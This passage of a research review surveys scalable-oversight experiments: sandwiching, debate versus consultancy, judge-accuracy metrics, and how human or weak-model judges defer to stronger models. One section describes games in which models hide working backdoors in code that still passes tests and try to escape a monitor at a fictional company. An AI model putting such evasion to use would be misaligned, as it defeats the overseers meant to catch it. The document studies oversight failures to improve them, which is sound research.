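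The formula also assumes that every answer is independent of the others, which in a sandwiching experiment would require a new question and a new person for each answer. In 2022 the four scored participants gave 400 assisted answers per task, but to the same 100 questions. If a question has a misleading option, several people will choose it, and the fourth wrong answer adds little information to the first three. If k people answer the same question and the correlation between their errors is r, their answers are equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1) × r) independent ones. For twelve people and a correlation of 0.2, that is 3.75. If each of them answers the same 100 questions, their 1,200 answers contain as much information as 375 independent ones. To get the equivalent of 1,200 independent answers, a team would need 320 questions and 3,840 answers.

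Related questions also make a score less certain than it appears. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on several test sets, first treating all questions as independent and then allowing for groups of related questions. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, allowing for the groups tripled the standard error. Since the required sample grows with the square of the standard error, a test like DROP needs about nine times as many questions as a formula that assumes independence suggests. QuALITY also has several questions on each story.

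Having the same people answer many questions also reduces precision, since someone who is good at trivia is good at it on all 100 questions. In 2022, dropping one MMLU participant shifted the floor by more than the 5 points under discussion here.

Giving both protocols the same questions makes the comparison more precise, because differences in difficulty partly cancel out. Miller recommends comparing models this way, question by question, and calls the gain in precision free. This is harder with people, because nobody can answer a question under debate and then answer it again under consultancy as if for the first time. Different people have to answer it under each protocol, so the differences between them remain.

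Models are cheaper to use as judges than people, but their answers aren't independent of one another. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families on 1,000 items. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Its joint accuracy was 72.0%, against 71.8% for the best single member. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the errors of ten models had an average correlation of about 0.21, and the ten were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges on 1,133 pairs of responses. Treating every vote as a separate observation produced a statistically significant result in 28% of panels where the proper analysis, with one observation per pair, did not. An experimenter who adds more model judges to the same questions will get narrower error bars but little more information.

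### Judge accuracy and the judge who always agrees

Most experiments on debate compare judge accuracy, the share of questions the judge answers correctly, between debate and consultancy, and don't calculate a gap. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that judge accuracy is the wrong thing to measure.

Their counterexample is a protocol they call OpenTrust. The model chooses an answer, and the judge always accepts it. The judge is then exactly as accurate as the model, and current models mostly answer truthfully. On a sample of GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time. A weak judge that evaluates answers independently will sometimes reject a good one, so OpenTrust will beat protocols that involve real scrutiny. But it provides no oversight,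 and its score would collapse if a model had an incentive to lie.

Using the model alone as the floor solves half of this problem. OpenTrust then recovers none of the gap, since the judge adds nothing to the model's own score. But if the model under test never lies, a protocol that is excellent at catching lies also recovers none of the gap. The experiment's findings still depend on how the model happens to behave.

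Researchers have tried to get around this by choosing the model's behaviour themselves. In the usual form of consultancy, they randomly assign the consultant to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues consider this a weak baseline, a criticism Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind had already made in 2024.

In consultancy, the judge hears only one side, which is the wrong one half of the time. If debate beats this baseline, that shows only that hearing both sides is better. Letting the judge decide alone is an even weaker baseline when the debaters have read a text that the judge hasn't, because the debate then gives the judge more information as well as better scrutiny.

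*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) deals with the agreeable judge in another way. In its experiments, a strong model proposes a solution to a coding or logic problem and a weaker model decides whether it is correct. If 74% of the solutions are correct, a judge who approves everything is 74% accurate despite catching no errors. The paper therefore reports macro-F1, the average of two scores, one for correct solutions and one for incorrect ones. Each score combines the share of those solutions the judge identifies with how often the judge is right when it gives that label. The judge who approves everything scores 0.85 on correct solutions and 0 on incorrect ones, for a macro-F1 of 0.43. Debate clearly outperformed consultancy on this measure for three of the five pairs of models, mostly because judges approved fewer wrong solutions. This matters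 for training, where approving a wrong solution rewards the model for bad reasoning. Macro-F1 is only useful, though, if the model makes enough mistakes for the judge to find.

### Agent score difference

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose measuring the model's incentive to tell the truth instead of the judge's success. They run a protocol twice on each question, once with the model arguing for the true answer and once with it arguing for the false one. Each time they record the probability that the judge gives to the answer the model argued for. The agent score difference is

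log p(true) − log p(false)

In their example, the judge believes a truthful model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6. With natural logarithms, the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6 ≈ 0.29. The two probabilities add up to more than 1 because they come from separate conversations. A positive result means a model gains more of the judge's approval by being truthful than by lying.

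In the same case, judge accuracy depends on how honest the model is. The judge is right whenever the model argues for the truth and wrong whenever it doesn't, so accuracy is 100% with an honest model, 50% with one that argues for a random side and 0% with one that always lies. The agent score difference is 0.29 with all three models. OpenTrust has an agent score difference of exactly 0, because the judge believes either answer completely and the model scores the same whether or not it lies.

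They also estimate how often a model that responds to these rewards would choose the truth. Their formula has a parameter for how strongly the model follows the reward. At a moderate setting of 1, a reward difference of 0.29 would lead the model to argue truthfully 57% of the time, an advantage too small to be a good safeguard.

The test of the measure used 100 problems from GSM8K, each with a plausible wrong answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The judge was GPT-4o mini. The five agents were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one. The test replaced the logarithms, which can produce infinite values, with a formula that simplifies to twice the difference between the two probabilities, so scores run from −2 to 2.

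| Protocol | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge decides alone | 1.24 |
| Judge reads one argument for one side | 1.23 |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 |

Debate came first, and consultancy came last, far behind. Consultancy differs from reading a single argument only in that the judge can ask the consultant questions, which seems to have made the judge easier to manipulate. Reading a single argument, used here as a simplified stand-in for training on human feedback, gave no better incentive than ignoring the AI altogether. Neither the length of the debate nor whether the debaters spoke at the same time or in turn made a significant difference.

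Debate's lead over the judge alone is small. When two identical debaters speak at the same time, the score depends only on the probability that the judge gives to the right answer. The scores correspond to average probabilities of about 0.81 for GPT-4o mini alone and 0.85 after such a debate. A judge that already answers most questions correctly leaves little room for any protocol to help, and 100 questions are few for detecting an improvement of this size. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues call the experiment demonstrative and ask for tests with more questions and models.

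They also acknowledge the measure's assumptions and limits. It compares simulated honesty with simulated lying, so it only works if today's models can do both convincingly when told to. It needs questions with known answers. It also averages over questions, but with a very capable model the worst case may matter more, since one piece of bad code could be enough for disaster. They found that in debate the incentive for truth grows as the agents become more persuasive, but they don't claim this trend would hold for superhuman models. The trend line is fitted to only five agents, so it is weak evidence even for current models.

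Human judges would make the measure more expensive. Each question needs two runs, and the same person can't do both without remembering the first, so a team would have to pay two people for every observation.

The benchmark came with a Python package so that other teams could add their own protocols, but the benchmark doesn't appear to have caught on. Recchia and colleagues mention the measure but score participants on accuracy and the probability they gave to the right answer. Elasky and colleagues use macro-F1. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, which appeared the same spring, also cites the benchmark but introduces its own score.

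### Oversight as a function of the skill gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, ask how the chance of successful oversight changes as the overseen model pulls ahead of its overseer. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, who tries to keep control, and a Houdini, who tries to escape it, and rate the players with the Elo system from chess. The probability that the Guard wins is

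1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) / 400))

Players with equal ratings each win half the time, and a player 400 points behind wins one game in eleven. In each game, every model gets one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini. The researchers plot these ratings against the model's general skill, measured by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They expect each rating to be flat for models too weak to play the game, rise with general skill in the middle, and level off once more general skill no longer helps.

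They tested this on four games:

- In Mafia, five villagers (the Guards) talk and vote to find the one player who is secretly eliminating them.
- In Debate, a judge (the Guard) decides between two debaters after three rounds, without seeing the source text.
- In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a malicious change in a program. The program must still pass its tests, and the Guard must fail to notice the change.
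- In Wargames, an AI at a fictional company tries to escape over five simulated months while a monitor tries to stop it. A third model narrates events and decides who won.

In Debate and Wargames, Guard ratings rose with general skill, while Houdini ratings barely rose. In Backdoor Code, the Houdinis gained more. Stronger models were better at writing working backdoors, but their working backdoors were no harder to detect. The Houdini rating in this game therefore measures programming skill as much as the ability to evade oversight, and the win rate alone doesn't show this.

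From the fitted lines they estimate how often oversight would succeed if the final model were 400 points ahead of the first overseer.

| Game | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

These estimates allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step must succeed, so the researchers multiply the probabilities and choose the number of steps that gives the highest overall probability. Suppose skill in the game rises point for point with general skill in both roles, and the first overseer is an even match for the final model in this game. Direct oversight then succeeds half the time. With one intermediate model halfway along, each of the two steps succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. Adding a third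 step lowers the overall probability to 56%.

The Debate figure needs a correction for chance. A judge who flips a coin gets 50%, as Engels and colleagues point out, so 51.7% is hardly better than guessing, whereas a random player almost never wins the other games. Elasky and colleagues correctly cite 51.7% as the highest success rate among the protocols tested, but this gives the wrong impression. The four games are also different tasks, so the table doesn't show whether debate would detect backdoors better than an unaided reviewer. To find out, a team would have to run several protocols on one task and compare how the Guard's rating rises under each.

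A bigger weakness is that the headline figures extend the fitted lines beyond the data and assume that neither side levels off. The 14 models ranged from 1103 to 1377 on Chatbot Arena, so the largest gap between any two was 274 points, not 400. The figures are also affected by the flaws of the Arena ratings, which partly reflect what users like. Debate used only 20 questions from each of four datasets.

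One advantage of this approach over the gap recovered is that it separates the overseer's skill from the overseen model's skill. Swapping in a stronger model should move the result along the curve, and only a better protocol should shift the curve itself. But drawing the curve requires many models at different skill levels. People can't easily take part, since each would need a rating on the same scale as the models, and the calculation doesn't include an estimate of the distance to the experts.

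## What human non-experts contribute

Engels and colleagues fitted their curves without human participants, but Cotra's design depends on human non-experts. If the non-experts know more than the researchers assumed, or trust the model where they should check it, the score changes even though the protocol is the same.

### Two ways to make a non-expert

Researchers can find non-experts by recruiting people who lack the relevant knowledge, or create them by withholding information from capable people. Anthropic used one method for each of its two tasks.

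Real ignorance is closer to the situation that worries safety researchers. Someone who knows no surgery can read the paragraph that settles a surgical question without recognizing the answer. People overseeing a model that surpasses every expert would often be in that position. But real ignorance is hard to control, because recruits always know something, and what they know varies by person and by question. Researchers also need specialists to write the questions and check the answers.

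Hiding information gives researchers more control. If the questions are about an invented story that the judges haven't read, the judges can't know the answers in advance, and anyone who reads the story can serve as the expert. But these judges could understand the story if they had it, so the right quotation can give them all the expertise they need. The experiments also guarantee that quotations are genuine, whereas someone judging whether a model's plan is safe may have no evidence that reliable. Good results with hidden texts show that people can weigh genuine evidence selected by interested parties. Overseers judging a model's plan would need that skill, along with others.

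With a time limit, judges can check a few claims against the text, so their scores partly reflect how well they skim.

### Arguments for readers in a hurry

A group based mainly at New York University, which included Bowman, ran two time-limit experiments before the Anthropic paper appeared. Human writers took the place of the language model in both.

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 freelance writers to read QuALITY stories. For each question, the writers argued for either the correct answer or a tempting wrong one in at most 500 characters and attached one to three quotations. They earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and a larger one if that answer was wrong. The judges were 194 Mechanical Turk workers, who had 90 seconds with the story to choose between the two answers.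 They rotated through three conditions: the story alone, the story with the quotations, and the story with both quotations and arguments.

The researchers sorted the questions into three groups by how they had chosen the wrong answer. In every group, the quotations raised accuracy by 4 to 10 points, and adding the arguments then lowered it by 2 to 5 points. The researchers interpreted this as showing no clear effect of the arguments.

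Judges were partly swayed by features unrelated to whether an answer was correct. They were slightly more likely to choose an answer with a longer argument, and each extra quotation attached to an answer raised its share of choices by about 4 percentage points. In a follow-up survey, 21 of 91 workers said they had ignored the arguments, some because they found the arguments too misleading. That is reasonable when the source is wrong half the time, but it means that nearly a quarter of these judges weren't using the protocol.

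One possible explanation was that the two writers had worked independently, so neither argument exposed the flaws in the other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues therefore added counter-arguments. Sixteen judges had up to five minutes for each judgment and could abstain if unsure. Under the first bonus scheme, which made it worth answering at 60% confidence, judges who read the arguments and counter-arguments were wrong on 20.7% of questions, compared with 17.5% for judges who saw only the story and quotations. The researchers then changed the bonuses so that answering paid only above 75% confidence. Errors fell to about 13% in both groups, and abstentions rose to about a fifth of all responses. None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant.

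Poor writing doesn't seem to be the reason. Team members rated a sample of the arguments, and every type averaged above 7 out of 10. They did notice that both answers were defensible for some questions, such as those about a story's mood. Debate can't settle such questions, and they limit the accuracy any protocol can reach.

The choice of judges affected the scores too. Parrish and colleagues tried out 32 judges in a pilot and kept the better half, whereas Anthropic had dropped its two best participants. The floors from the two studies therefore can't be compared.

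### Debates about a story the judge cannot read

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) did not let the judge read the story. They describe their design as a variant of sandwiching in which human debaters stand in for a powerful future model. Their 19 participants served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, and six were members of the research team.

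A debate went as follows:

1. The judge read the question and two possible answers, and stated how likely each one was.
2. Two debaters, who had the whole story, wrote opening statements without seeing each other's. Each turn allowed 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotations that the software marked as genuine.
3. The judge commented, asked questions and updated the probabilities. The debaters then replied in turn.
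4. After any round the judge could stop, and the current probabilities became the verdict.

The judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they assigned to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. An extra round lowered the score as much as reducing that probability from 100% to about 97%. Each round revealed at most 1.8% of an average story, but without the penalty the debaters could go on until they had quoted all of it, and the judge would no longer be a non-expert.

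Debate was compared with consultancy, in which an adviser had twice the space and argued for the correct answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter.

| Experiment | Judges | Comparison condition | Comparison accuracy | Accuracy with debate | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one argument per side | 194 crowd workers | Story for 90 seconds, with quotations | 73.3% | 71.7% | Not measured |
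| Parrish and colleagues, with counter-arguments | 16 freelancers | Story for five minutes, with quotations | 74.8% | 72.2% | Not measured |
| Michael and colleagues | 19, mostly student debaters | One adviser, right half the time | 74% | 84% | Close to 100% |

The first row covers the questions, roughly half of the total, on which both of the team's methods picked the same wrong answer. The second row gives the final judgments under the first bonus scheme, with abstentions counted as failures.

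The hidden-text experiment has the clearest floor and ceiling. Before the debate started, judges gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55% in 91% of cases, so the floor is 50%. The ceiling is 100%, because the researchers used only questions that every untimed reader in the QuALITY project had answered correctly. Debate closes 68% of the gap between floor and ceiling, and consultancy closes 48%.

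This result doesn't contradict the two earlier ones, because the studies used different comparison conditions. Parrish and colleagues compared arguments against a baseline of quotations alone, which already included the most useful part of the protocol. Michael and colleagues had no quotations-only condition, so some of the 10-point lead may come from the second side's quotations rather than its arguments.

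The two conditions also overlapped only partly, because debates began in February 2023 and the team didn't develop consultancy until June. By then the judges had more practice, partly because they learned the correct answer after each session. The extra practice would, if anything, have helped consultancy.

When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate and consultancy did equally well. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 was not yet good enough at arguing or deceiving for a difference to appear. Their error analysis fits this. In 46% of the mistaken verdicts in human debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, which a more skilled debater would do less often. In human consultancies, 52% of the errors came from advisers obscuring the evidence, which a more skilled adviser would do better.

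Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this idea in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using language models of different strengths as the experts. According to Recchia and colleagues, judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and so became less accurate, and debate did better than consultancy. Here too, consultants argued for the correct answer only half the time, so a judge who always believed them would score 50%.

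Invented stories also remove the opinions that real overseers would bring. Rahman et al. (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited judges with either mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 and had them assess factual claims. Debate was 4% to 10% more accurate than consultancy across claims about COVID-19 and climate change. On the COVID-19 claims, judges with mainstream views gained up to 15.2%, and sceptics who had started out wrong gained 4.7%. Consultancy also raised mainstream judges' confidence more than debate did, even when they were wrong both before and after the session. A protocol that works on judges without opinions may therefore help much less when judges start with a mistaken belief.

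Consultancy of this kind is a convenient baseline because the adviser is wrong about half the time, which gives researchers plenty of errors to study. But people have little reason to defer to such an adviser. They are more likely to defer to real assistants, which choose their own answers and which people know are mostly right.

### Answering or deferring

Recchia and colleagues, whose paper appeared in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026, wanted to know how Anthropic's participants had done better with the model's help than either the model or the participants did alone. Bowman gave Recchia's team the transcripts of the 2022 experiment and of a replication that his own team had run with a stronger model.

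On MMLU, participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong. They were most accurate when they sent none. Each additional message was associated with 7% lower odds of a correct answer. In the replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8 messages. On QuALITY, conversation length made no difference to accuracy in either dataset.

Recchia and colleagues infer that part of the MMLU gain may come from participants answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. The transcripts don't prove this, since people would also ask more questions about harder items if they were examining the model carefully. But this strategy would be enough to produce a large gain, as an invented example shows.

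Suppose a person answers 100 questions with two possible answers each. She knows 30 of the answers and can only guess at the other 70, so alone she would get about 65 right (30 plus half of 70). With a model, she answers the 30 she knows and copies the model's answers to the rest without checking them.

| Model | Right on the 30 she knows | Right on the other 70 | Model alone | Person with model | Gain over model |
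|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 21 | 49 | 70 | 79 | 9 |
| Stronger | 27 | 57 | 84 | 87 | 3 |
| Knows everything she knows | 30 | 62 | 92 | 92 | 0 |

The assisted non-expert's gain over the model is the number of questions that she knows and the model gets wrong. Once the model has learned everything she knows, that number is zero, and she catches none of the model's eight remaining mistakes. Meanwhile, her gain over her own unaided score grows from 14 questions to 27. The recovered share of the gap between her unaided score and the ceiling of 100 therefore rises from 0.40 to 0.77, even as her contribution falls to zero.

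The real MMLU figures fit this strategy surprisingly well. If participants either knew an answer or guessed among four, their unaided 57.2% means that they knew about 43% of the answers. Had they copied the model's direct answers on the remaining 57%, where it would be right 57.2% of the time, they would have scored

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 0.76

The participants scored 75.4% on MMLU, which matches an estimate of what they would have scored by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. The estimate assumes that they could tell which answers they knew and that the model was no better on those questions than on the others. The second assumption is doubtful because questions that are easy for people are often easy for models, and such an overlap would lower the estimate. Many participants did cross-examine the model, so the match doesn't show that they simply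 accepted its answers, but it does show that the MMLU score can't distinguish cross-examination from no scrutiny at all.

QuALITY is different because participants don't know the stories in advance. Recchia and colleagues conclude that the strategy would have been useless there, which is slightly too strong. Participants working alone for five minutes got 49% right, compared with 25% for guessing, so they must have found some answers themselves. But the same calculation gives about 72%, and participants with the model scored 77%, so the QuALITY gain is the better evidence that people added something by checking. They could search the text for the model's quotations, a kind of help that is available in hidden-information designs but not when people really lack the knowledge.

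### People against a model that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions chosen so that the answer-or-defer strategy would not work. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language with strict grammatical rules. Each question had two possible answers, and the model answered exactly three quarters of them correctly. Participants knew only that the model was right most of the time.

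In the first experiment, 192 people recruited on the research platform Prolific gave a first guess on each question, talked to GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked and then answered again. They could not use outside sources, and their instructions included the tactics that Anthropic's participants had found useful. Half of them also read an argument from the model for each of the two answers before the conversation, which amounts to a one-round debate.

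On average, participants raised the probability they gave to the model's answer from 53% to 81%. Those who had not read the arguments got 69% of their final answers correct, significantly below the model's 75%. Those who had read them got 73% correct, not significantly different from the model's score.

Participants who had read the arguments moved less towards the model's answer and were more accurate on the questions it got wrong. This came from an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance, but it is the result that matters most for oversight. The arguments also made probability estimates worse overall, because the model was right 75% of the time and someone who confidently follows such a model will usually be right.

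Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which a participant reached the right answer although the model had originally got it wrong. In 20 of them, the model supported the correct answer this time. In 40, participants caught the model in contradictions, pieced together the answer from several replies, or both. Catching contradictions is a form of checking, but the researchers doubt it would expose false claims that a model makes consistently.

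For the second experiment, the researchers looked for people with more time and commitment. They paid 106 British freelancers $17.50 a question to answer 48 questions over several weeks. Participants first estimated the probability of each answer, then estimated again after reading GPT-4's answer and explanation. They gave a final estimate after researching the question online for about 20 minutes without AI tools. Half also received six research questions GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. For the Lojban sentence "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", for example, GPT-4 suggested looking up the two candidate words for "cry", one of which means "scream".

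The group with the research questions got 73% right and the group without them 74%. Accepting GPT-4's answers would have yielded 75%. In the first wave of 67 participants, the research questions significantly reduced accuracy, though only by 2 points. The difference disappeared in the second wave of 39, who received $15 for every correct answer, but that wave was too small to show whether the payment was the reason.

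Online research made participants more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. The researchers measured confidence in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of an answer and the probability of the alternative. If someone weighs evidence correctly, researching a wrong answer should lower its log odds on average, though not for every question. Instead, the log odds of wrong answers rose, including in the second wave, despite the bonus for correct answers. They rose more for right answers, so the research had some value.

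Their written explanations suggest how this happened. One participant found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be right. Another could not follow the legal material and leaned towards the model because it was usually correct. Both treated their failure to find a contradiction as support for the answer. But a non-expert in surgery may fail to find or recognise a contradiction whether the answer is right or wrong.

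Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. Other factors may also have contributed. GPT-4 got only 12 of the 48 questions wrong, and the same online sources may mislead both people and models on those 12. Much of GPT-4's help on these items was also poor. Legal, medical and Lojban experts judged that only 39% of the research questions it suggested for them were likely to steer a non-expert towards the right answer.

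Another ten people did the same research without seeing any AI output and averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion, but these results suggest that 20 minutes with a search engine helped about as much as GPT-4's answer, and that having both helped no more than having either one.

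The researchers write that their null results "say little regarding the promise of scalable oversight more broadly". They tested simple protocols on questions with two answers, and did not test debate over several rounds. But the results do show that people who know a model is usually right can spend a long time on its answers and still do no better than if they had copied them.

### Checks for a study with human judges

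Some of the problems in these experiments are easy to avoid. Researchers can choose judges by a pre-test, as Parrish and colleagues did. They can give some judges the evidence without the arguments, to test whether the debate helps beyond supplying quotations. An unaided group should have the same time and sources as the assisted one. Without the comparison group of ten people who only searched the web, researchers could easily have credited GPT-4 with everything participants learned in 20 minutes of research.

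Recchia and colleagues add a check that most designs leave out, which is to show judges the model's own answer first and then test whether the protocol can still change their minds. This imitates real oversight, where overseers will often know or be able to guess the model's answer before they apply any protocol. If the question is whether a powerful model is aligned, for example, its answer will presumably be yes, and the people checking may already be inclined to believe it.

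The most important check is to compare the protocol with plain deference. Let p be the share of questions that the model answers correctly. If judges reject a share x of its wrong answers and a share y of its right ones, and each question has two options, their accuracy is

p × (1 − y) + (1 − p) × x

Judges who always accept the model's answer score p, the model's accuracy. Judges who catch a share x of its errors and reject a share y of its correct answers do better only if (1 − p) × x is greater than p × y. If the model is right 75% of the time, judges who catch half of its errors must reject fewer than one in six of its correct answers to beat deference. If it is right 95% of the time, they must reject fewer than about one in 38. Beating deference therefore becomes harder as models improve, even if the judges stay just as good at spotting errors.

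For this reason, a study needs to report x and y as well as overall accuracy. A protocol that catches half of all errors could be valuable against a model that has begun to mislead people, even if judges would do better by simply accepting the model's answers while it is honest. Measuring x takes many wrong answers, and a model that is right 95% of the time gives only 60 in 1,200 answers. Making the model argue for the wrong side half the time produces enough wrong answers but gives judges no reason to trust it, so a study needs both settings to find out whether people catch errors they don't expect.

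Open consultancy is another baseline, besides plain deference, for a model that chooses its own answers. The model argues for the answer it has chosen, and the judge decides whether to believe it. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which human judges using an oversight protocol had outperformed open consultancy with a frontier model as the consultant. Their own version was fairly mild, since Fabien Roger, who introduced the term in 2024, had proposed first training the model to convince its evaluator.

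## Models in place of people

Each of those checks needs another group of people, and people are the slowest part of a sandwiching experiment. Bowman estimated in 2022 that setting up an experiment with enough annotators for clear results usually took several weeks. Even on a simple task, he expected each person to need at least tens of minutes per question. He suggested replacing the non-expert with a second language model that is too weak to do the task alone, and called this artificial sandwiching.

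Once the basic set-up works, a team can try a new protocol in a few hours. It can also use any task that a weakened model fails, as long as that model is good enough to play the human's part. In one of Bowman's two examples, a small model judges a debate between two stronger models about MMLU questions. In the other, a model that can only take in short texts answers a question about a long document by cross-examining a model that can take in long ones.

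Replacing people with models gives researchers no practice in working with people, or with the particular ways models fail to do what people want. Bowman's main worry was that the two models may differ only in ability if they are a small and a large version of the same assistant. The small model's best strategy is then to ask the large one for the answer and accept it. Such an experiment rewards deference and reveals little about oversight, so researchers have to give the weak model some reason to distrust the strong one. Debate does this because one debater has to argue for the wrong answer, but Bowman also wanted to test protocols without a built-in opponent and had no good general solution for them.

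Two readers suggested experiments similar to ones run later. One said that sandwiching interested him because the person has to communicate a goal to a more competent AI, and a debate about multiple-choice questions doesn't require that. He proposed giving the small model a goal in a hidden prompt and checking whether the large model ends up pursuing it. The other proposed a chess experiment in which a weak player can consult a strong one that sometimes recommends random or subtly losing moves. Bowman wasn't sure that learning from such a noisy adviser was a problem specific to alignment.

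### A weaker model as the judge

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, ran a debate experiment at Google DeepMind that took about five million model calls. Gemini Pro 1.5 argued, and the judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. These judges replaced the non-experts, and fixed answer keys replaced the experts. The experiment used nine tasks with 128 questions each.

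Most earlier debates between models had hidden a text from the judge. Kenton and colleagues expected superhuman AI to differ from people in reasoning and knowledge as well, so they used three types of task:

- In the three extractive tasks, one of which is QuALITY, only the debaters can see the article, as in the human debates about hidden stories.
- In closed tasks, both sides see the same question and differ only in skill. The five tasks cover general knowledge, mathematics, logic and very hard science questions.
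- The one multimodal task has college-level questions that include images.

Each question has two possible answers. In debate and ordinary consultancy, the researchers assign the sides. Kenton and colleagues also tested open consultancy and introduced open debate, in which one debater argues for the answer it would give if asked directly and the other argues against it. They compared these four protocols with a judge that answers alone and, on the extractive tasks, with a judge given the article.

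Debate beat ordinary consultancy on every task, but consultancy is a weak baseline because the consultant is wrong half the time. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate improved accuracy on the extractive tasks, though not to the level of a judge with the article. On the other tasks it gave weaker judges a small advantage or none. These results matter more for artificial sandwiching, because in the closed tasks the judge is less able, not just less informed. With 128 questions, each accuracy near 75% has a standard error of almost 4 points, so a small advantage on a single task could be chance. The multimodal task had no weaker judge, because Gemini Pro 1.5 was the only judge that could process images.

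The open protocols deal better with Bowman's worry because the strong model makes its own errors instead of being told to mislead. When the consultant chose its own answer, the judges were as easily convinced by wrong answers as by right ones, so training a model on their verdicts would risk reinforcing its mistakes. In open debate, judges did a little worse than in open consultancy when the debater had chosen the right answer and much better when it had chosen the wrong one. A protocol needs to offer that trade-off when a model is usually right and people tend to defer to it.

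Stronger debaters also made judges more accurate, but by less than in previous studies. Longer debates, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning by the judge made little difference.

Kenton and colleagues remained optimistic about debate for two reasons. The theory's guarantees cover only debaters trained on the judge's verdicts, and their debaters weren't. They also suspected that developers train models to answer questions far more often than to judge arguments, which would make model judges better at answering questions alone than at weighing a debate. They suggested training judges for the task and comparing them with human judges. The second reason applies only to model judges, so a poor result for debate may be due more to using models in place of people than to the protocol.

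### When a critic helps

The models of 2024 are now far behind the best, and newer ones allow a closer look at the mixed results on closed tasks. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal have a strong model write a solution to a programming problem or an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, which requires inferring a rule from coloured grids and producing the exact output grid. A second copy of the model then criticises or endorses the solution, depending on its own assessment. A weaker model sees the problem, the solution and the exchange, and decides whether the solution is correct. In consultancy, by contrast, the judge sees arguments only from the model that wrote the solution.

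The next table gives the gains in macro-F1 for each pair of models. "Solves alone" is the share of problems each model gets right by itself. The last column is the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had checked the solution or the critic's claims itself.

| Strong model and judge | Task | Solves alone (strong model, judge) | Gain from debate over consultancy | Judge checked (consultancy, debate) |
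|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61%, 29% | 15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63%, 13% | 14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | 14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | 1.4 points | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 points | 67%, 53% |

The skill gap between the strong model and its judge doesn't explain the pattern. Qwen3.5-122B and gpt-oss-120B are each 9 points ahead of their judges, but debate helped only the Qwen judge. In every pair, the strong model was better at checking solutions than at writing them, so that alone doesn't explain the pattern either.

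Elasky and colleagues found that two conditions separated the successes from the failures. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge has to check the critic's objection rather than just summarise it. The two weakest judges checked less after seeing a critique.

In a successful case, a program had to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number s. The program rejected s only if s was smaller than n, but the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge worked through the sample inputs and approved the program. The critic pointed out the true minimum and gave a failing input, n = 3 and s = 3. The judge derived the minimum of 5 for itself and rejected the program.

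In one failed case, the program gave a wrong answer for n = 0, and the critic correctly pointed this out. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrote a table of checks in which it wrongly stated that the program had a special rule for n = 0, and it rejected the objection.

The critic's opening message provided almost all the benefit. In the three successful pairs, judges who saw only this message agreed with judges who saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. One round of criticism is therefore an easy protocol to try with people as well.

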